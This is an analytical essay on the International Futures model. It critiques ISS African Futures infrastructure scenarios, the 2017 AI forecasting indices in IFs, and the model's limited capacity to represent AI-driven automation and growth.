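According to its African Futures technical page, ISS changes the model so that countries produce more energy, especially from renewables, and energy technology gets cheaper faster. More homes get electricity, and less power is lost in transmission. Broadband spreads faster and costs less to install, and governments pave more roads and spend more on ports, railways and airports. ISS does not use mfpadd here, so any extra productivity has to come through the drivers.

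An earlier edition, ISS African Futures' *Leapfrogging* (October 2024), gives the size of many of the changes. ISS raised renewable energy production by 20% and cut its capital cost per unit of output by 20%. It raised fixed broadband by 50%, mobile broadband by 300% and rural electricity access by 15–27%. It also reduced the informal economy's share of GDP by 3–14%, reasoning that digital identification and payments help small businesses join the formal economy.

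Assuming a large increase in a technology does not always change the forecast much. The 300% increase in mobile broadband added only three subscriptions per 100 people by 2043 because mobile broadband was already spreading fast on the Current Path.

The 2026 edition gives these results for 2050:

| Africa in 2050 | Current Path | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Roads that are paved | 59% | 66% |
| People without electricity | 543 million | 273 million |
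| Fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people | 29 | 47 |
| Mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people | 149 | 151 |
| Renewable share of energy production | 34% | 45% |
| People in extreme poverty | about 362 million | 299 million |

GDP per capita is about $510 higher than on the Current Path, after adjusting for local prices, and Africa's total GDP is $948 billion higher. ISS African Futures also reports average growth of 6% a year instead of 5%, but rounding must exaggerate that difference, because a full extra point a year from 2027 to 2050 would make the economy about 24% larger. Its Africa-wide report puts Current Path GDP at $6.36 trillion in 2043, which would grow to about $8.9 trillion in 2050 at 5% a year. The $948 billion gain is about 11% of that, which implies slightly less than half a point of extra growth a year.

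Even 11% looks high. ISS describes the result as in line with earlier studies, including World Bank research in which a 10% increase in infrastructure raised output by 0.1% for transport, 0.5% for energy and 0.3% for digital. In the scenario, the paved share of roads rises by 12%, electricity access by 13% and fixed broadband by 62%. At the World Bank's rates, those improvements would add less than 3% to GDP.

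This comparison is crude because paving a road is different from building one, and the scenario also includes ports, railways and a large increase in energy production, which IFs counts directly in GDP. But the gap is large, and the cost also looks low. Governments spend an average of $21 billion a year more than on the Current Path, or about $500 billion over the whole period, and GDP in 2050 alone is higher by almost twice that total. The government spending figure may leave out part of the real cost, because IFs does not separately model projects that governments and private companies fund together.

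The results also depend heavily on how much ISS changes each variable. In the Africa-wide report, ISS African Futures finds that a scenario with the same name raises GDP per capita in 2043 by only $100, from $6,210 to $6,310. Seven fewer years of growth explain some of the difference from the 2026 result, but the scenario also changes the variables less. Fixed broadband rises by about three subscriptions per 100 people by 2043, compared with 18 by 2050 in the later edition.

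That $100 is the smallest gain among the eight scenarios in the Africa-wide report. The largest, $380, comes from full implementation of the African Continental Free Trade Area. ISS says infrastructure ranks low partly because it mostly enables productivity growth rather than driving it directly, and partly because water, sanitation and irrigation belong to other scenarios. It concludes that free trade and better governance are the two most powerful options.

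But the technical page shows that the free-trade scenario includes an increase in mfpadd. The increase may well be reasonable, since ISS checked the overall result against more detailed studies by organisations such as the World Bank and the African Development Bank. Even so, ISS entered part of the productivity gain from free trade by hand, while the gain from infrastructure had to come through the drivers. A government choosing between a trade agreement and a power grid should therefore not rely on that ranking.

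## Artificial intelligence and the limits of modelling abrupt technological change

The IFs productivity formula has no term for artificial intelligence (AI), but the model's developers added a set of indices to IFs to forecast AI itself from 2015 to 2100 (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues 2017, *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact*). They distinguished three stages. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognising faces. General AI can do a range of tasks it has never seen or prepared for. Superintelligence far exceeds people in almost every field.

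### The 2017 indices

Six indices describe narrow AI on a scale from 0 (no development) to 10 (complete development):

| Index | Score in 2015 | Meaning of a score of 10 | Default forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet of Things (connected devices) | 2 | Smart homes and cities are normal in developed urban areas, and personal data is safe | 9 around 2038 |
| Computer vision | 3 | Machines see as well as people and are hard to fool | 9–10 around 2040 |
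| Machine learning | 3 | Machines learn almost any task as well as a person | – |
| Natural language processing | 2 | Machines transcribe and translate with about 95% accuracy and hold complex conversations on many topics | 9–10 around 2050 |
| Robotics | 1 or 2 | Robots do a wide range of tasks without preparation | 9–10 around 2050 |
| Reasoning | 1 | Machines match people in reasoning, planning, language, vision and decisions | 5 around 2040 |

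No standard dataset of AI progress existed, so Scott and colleagues set the starting scores by judgement, after looking at contest results, market sizes and research publications. Their paper gives two starting scores for robotics. They estimated growth rates from similar evidence, and growth slows as an index nears 10.

Some of the scores are easy to dispute. Scott and colleagues report that Microsoft had cut its error rate on a standard transcription test to 5.9% by 2016, close to the 95% accuracy required for a score of 10. They still gave language a starting score of 2, because machines struggled with background noise, children's voices and real conversation.

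A seventh index, machine IQ, roughly follows the human IQ scale. General AI arrives when reasoning reaches 5 and the other five indices reach 10. Machine IQ is then about 60, equivalent to that of a person of very low intelligence. It rises with the reasoning index towards a ceiling of 200, and scores of 180 or more count as superintelligence.

In the default forecast, general AI could appear as early as 2040. Machine IQ reaches the human average between 2046 and 2050, 144 around 2056 and about 180 by 2090. The 2040 date contradicts the model's rule for general AI, since the language and robotics indices don't get close to 10 until about 2050. The reasoning index alone seems to set the date. The model also uses a reasoning score of 10 inconsistently, to mean human ability in its definitions and superintelligence in its machine IQ formula.

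The curve also slows oddly as the formula nears its ceiling. Machine IQ takes about 16 years to climb from 60 to 144 and another 34 to reach 180, even though Scott and colleagues expected general AI to attract money and expertise, which would speed up further progress.

Two pairs of scenarios vary the pace of AI progress. The first pair doubles or halves the pace and also changes the level AI reaches by 2100. The second makes progress 50% faster or slower but keeps that level the same.

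| Scenario | General AI | Superintelligence | Machine IQ in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Path | 2040–2050 | about 2090 | about 180 |
| Accelerated AI | about 2030 | mid-century | about 350 |
| Stalled AI | about 2051 or later | not this century | 90–100 |
| Accelerated AI (2) | 2035–2038 | mid-century | about 180 |
| Stalled AI (2) | 2060s | not this century | about 150 |

### The forecasts against AI in late 2026

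AI systems in late 2026 transcribe speech, translate between major languages and hold long conversations on almost any topic. These abilities meet the paper's definition of a 10 for language, more than 20 years earlier than the default forecast projects.

Reasoning has exceeded its forecast by even more. If the index had grown steadily from 1 in 2015 towards 5 in 2040, it would now be between 2 and 3. When Scott and colleagues chose the starting score, the only uses of machine reasoning they listed were checking mathematical proofs and putting mathematics into formal language. AI systems now prove famous open problems themselves, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They comfortably exceed the "low-level, basic" general intelligence that a 5 represents. It is harder to say whether they deserve a 10, partly because the definition also requires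 a sense of purpose, and the paper offers no test for that.

Scott and colleagues also wrongly expected reasoning to develop most slowly and hold back general AI. Reasoning has advanced much faster than robotics. Their rule requires a score of 10 for robotics as well, so it would still classify today's systems as narrow AI, even though those systems handle many tasks they have never seen.

The dates were conventional for 2017. The paper cites two expert surveys with median dates. Respondents gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 in one and by 2050 in the other. The "Accelerated AI" scenario came closer than the default, which partly supports the decision to make the pace adjustable.

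### AI without economic effects

No other part of IFs used the results of the 2017 indices (they had no forward links), so better dates would not have changed the economic forecast. Machine IQ could reach 60 or 350 without changing productivity, employment or trade.

Scott and colleagues proposed adding links in those three areas, with adjustable parameters for the strength of each effect. The trade link would have covered the possibilities that automation lets companies move factories back from low-wage countries and that AI reduces trade in oil by helping grids use more wind and solar power.

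Choosing the parameters would have been hard. For jobs, the paper cites an Oxford estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation, and an OECD estimate of 9% on average across its member countries. Much of the difference comes from whether a study treats a job as a single unit or as a set of tasks, only some of which machines can do. The modelled labour market would be very different depending on which estimate the link was based on.

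When the Pardee Institute announced the paper, it promised to keep developing AI forecasts in IFs. The later economic documentation gives little sign that the links were added. It cites several works on how IFs represents technology, including a 2022 paper with Scott as first author, but its detailed account of productivity includes no AI driver. In a note on the next steps for the labour model, the Pardee Center discusses the disruptive effects of AI on jobs as something to consider "when/if we do ultimately represent those", and suggests that AI should affect demand for formal workers outside agriculture. So the documented model had no link from AI to jobs, and probably none to productivity.

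Researchers have since combined IFs projections with other assumptions to study automation. Bennett, Bloom and colleagues (2026) examined how population change and automation could affect employment by 2050 in *The future of jobs in an era of demographic and technological transformation*, a policy brief for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. They found that the world could need up to one billion new jobs under moderate automation. Developing economies face growing pressure to create jobs, while advanced economies face a higher risk of losing them to machines.

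The billion refers to jobs that need to be created, not jobs that AI is forecast to eliminate. David Bloom and Klaus Prettner, who co-wrote the brief, had helped make a similar estimate for 2020–2030. That estimate, in *The Future of Work* (Abeliansky, Algur and colleagues, 2020), combined population growth, changes in the share of people who work or seek work, target unemployment rates and automation. If the new brief follows the same approach, many of the billion jobs would be needed even without automation, because more people will want work.

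The Pardee Institute credits IFs with projections used in the brief. These are most likely the projections of population and labour supply, since IFs forecasts both. The automation rates probably came from another source, because the documented model cannot produce them. If so, IFs can help estimate how many people will need work in Nigeria in 2050, but not how many jobs automation will eliminate.

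### Where the equations resist a break

With default settings, IFs would project almost the same future whether or not AI took over much of the world's research and office work in the 2030s.

The leader rate would stay at about 1% a year, even if AI made research faster and the new discoveries made AI better still.

Some benefits of AI could still enter the model through the drivers. AI tutors might raise test scores, for example, and better software might make governments more effective. But the model damps unusually large contributions, which would limit the gain. This damping builds in the assumption that no single technology can transform an economy.

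A boom that had already begun would also have little influence on the forecast. Suppose AI raises American growth by 3 percentage points in the last two of the 20 years from which IFs estimates the country's growth tendency:

- The average for the latest five years rises by 2 × 3 ÷ 5 = 1.2 points.
- The growth tendency, which gives those five years half the weight, rises by 0.6 points.

Most of those 0.6 points would go into the American correction factor, which fades to zero, so IFs would treat the start of an AI boom as a temporary peculiarity of the United States. If all rich countries sped up together, part of the increase would go into the catch-up premium for high incomes instead. That part would last longer, and other countries would receive it as they reached those incomes.

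IFs also bases its labour market on past patterns. It calculates how many skilled and unskilled workers each sector needs per unit of output, using GDP per capita as a stand-in for technological progress. A country that becomes rich through AI therefore has the workforce needs that the model associates with high incomes. The model will not capture AI replacing accountants before cleaners. When unemployment is too high, the labour model adjusts wages to bring supply and demand back towards balance.

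The production function also limits how IFs can represent automation. With a capital weight of 0.4 and a fixed number of workers, ten times as much capital produces only 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as much output. Each new machine adds less than the last because there are too few people to work with it. If machines could do all the work themselves, ten times as many would produce roughly ten times as much. A Cobb-Douglas function can represent this only if the capital weight rises to one. In IFs the weight falls as countries get richer, so an AI boom in the model would make human labour more important to production.

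The same equation can also give results that are too optimistic. It lets extra capital make up for scarce labour without any hard limit, whereas a real economy might stall because of the few tasks that machines still can't do.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built its 2025 model GATE around this problem. In GATE, investment in chips and research increases the computing power available to AI, which allows AI to do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The extra output pays for further investment, so growth can accelerate without a user imposing it, although tasks that AI cannot yet do slow it down.

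GATE's results depend heavily on how much computing power full automation would require, which nobody knows. GATE also treats the world as one economy, so a government could not use it to estimate how AI would affect poverty in Kenya. IFs models individual countries in detail but does not model automation.

### Imposing a jump

The developers of IFs can fairly reply that the Base Case excludes abrupt breaks by design. Taylor Hanna, the Pardee Institute's director of research development, has also argued that AI's path is uncertain, while population, education, infrastructure and governance follow more established patterns. On this view, users should choose an assumption about how fast AI advances and use IFs to project how it interacts with those slower systems.

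Scott and colleagues collected several estimates that could help a user choose the size of a jump:

- Industrial robots added about 0.36 percentage points to labour productivity growth in 17 advanced economies between 1993 and 2007, according to researchers at Uppsala University and the London School of Economics.
- The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2017 that automation could raise global productivity by 0.8–1.4% a year.
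- The consulting firm Accenture estimated in 2016 that AI could make American labour productivity 35% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. Spread over 19 years, that is about 1.6% a year.

Each of the two forecasts is roughly as large as the whole leader rate, and both predate today's AI systems. They are also forecasts of labour productivity or of productivity in general, so they do not convert exactly into the multifactor productivity that IFs uses.

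If a user adds 1.4 percentage points to the leader rate, multifactor productivity is about 41% higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. IFs then calculates the effects on tax revenue, public services and household consumption. It forecasts poverty from household consumption and income inequality.

The Pardee Institute has done this kind of tracing for UNIDO, with a push for industrialisation and clean energy in place of an AI boom. *Can the world industrialize without overheating?* gives results of a kind that GATE cannot produce: in this scenario, 525 million fewer people live in poverty, 52 million fewer are undernourished and global carbon dioxide emissions fall by 6%.

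A user who imposes a jump also has to decide how it spreads. Raising the leader rate gives Chad the same extra productivity growth as the United States in the same year. The user can instead add growth to the United States alone, but in the documented formula the catch-up premium depends on a country's own income, so a wider gap with the United States would not by itself help other countries catch up faster. A realistic spread, with rich countries first and poor ones later, requires a separate schedule for each group of countries.

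The jump also does not explain who receives the resulting income. IFs divides income between households and firms using a function of GDP per capita. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, the model will not show it unless the user imposes that shift too. Household income drives the poverty forecast, so an AI scenario that only raises productivity could greatly overstate the gains for poor people.
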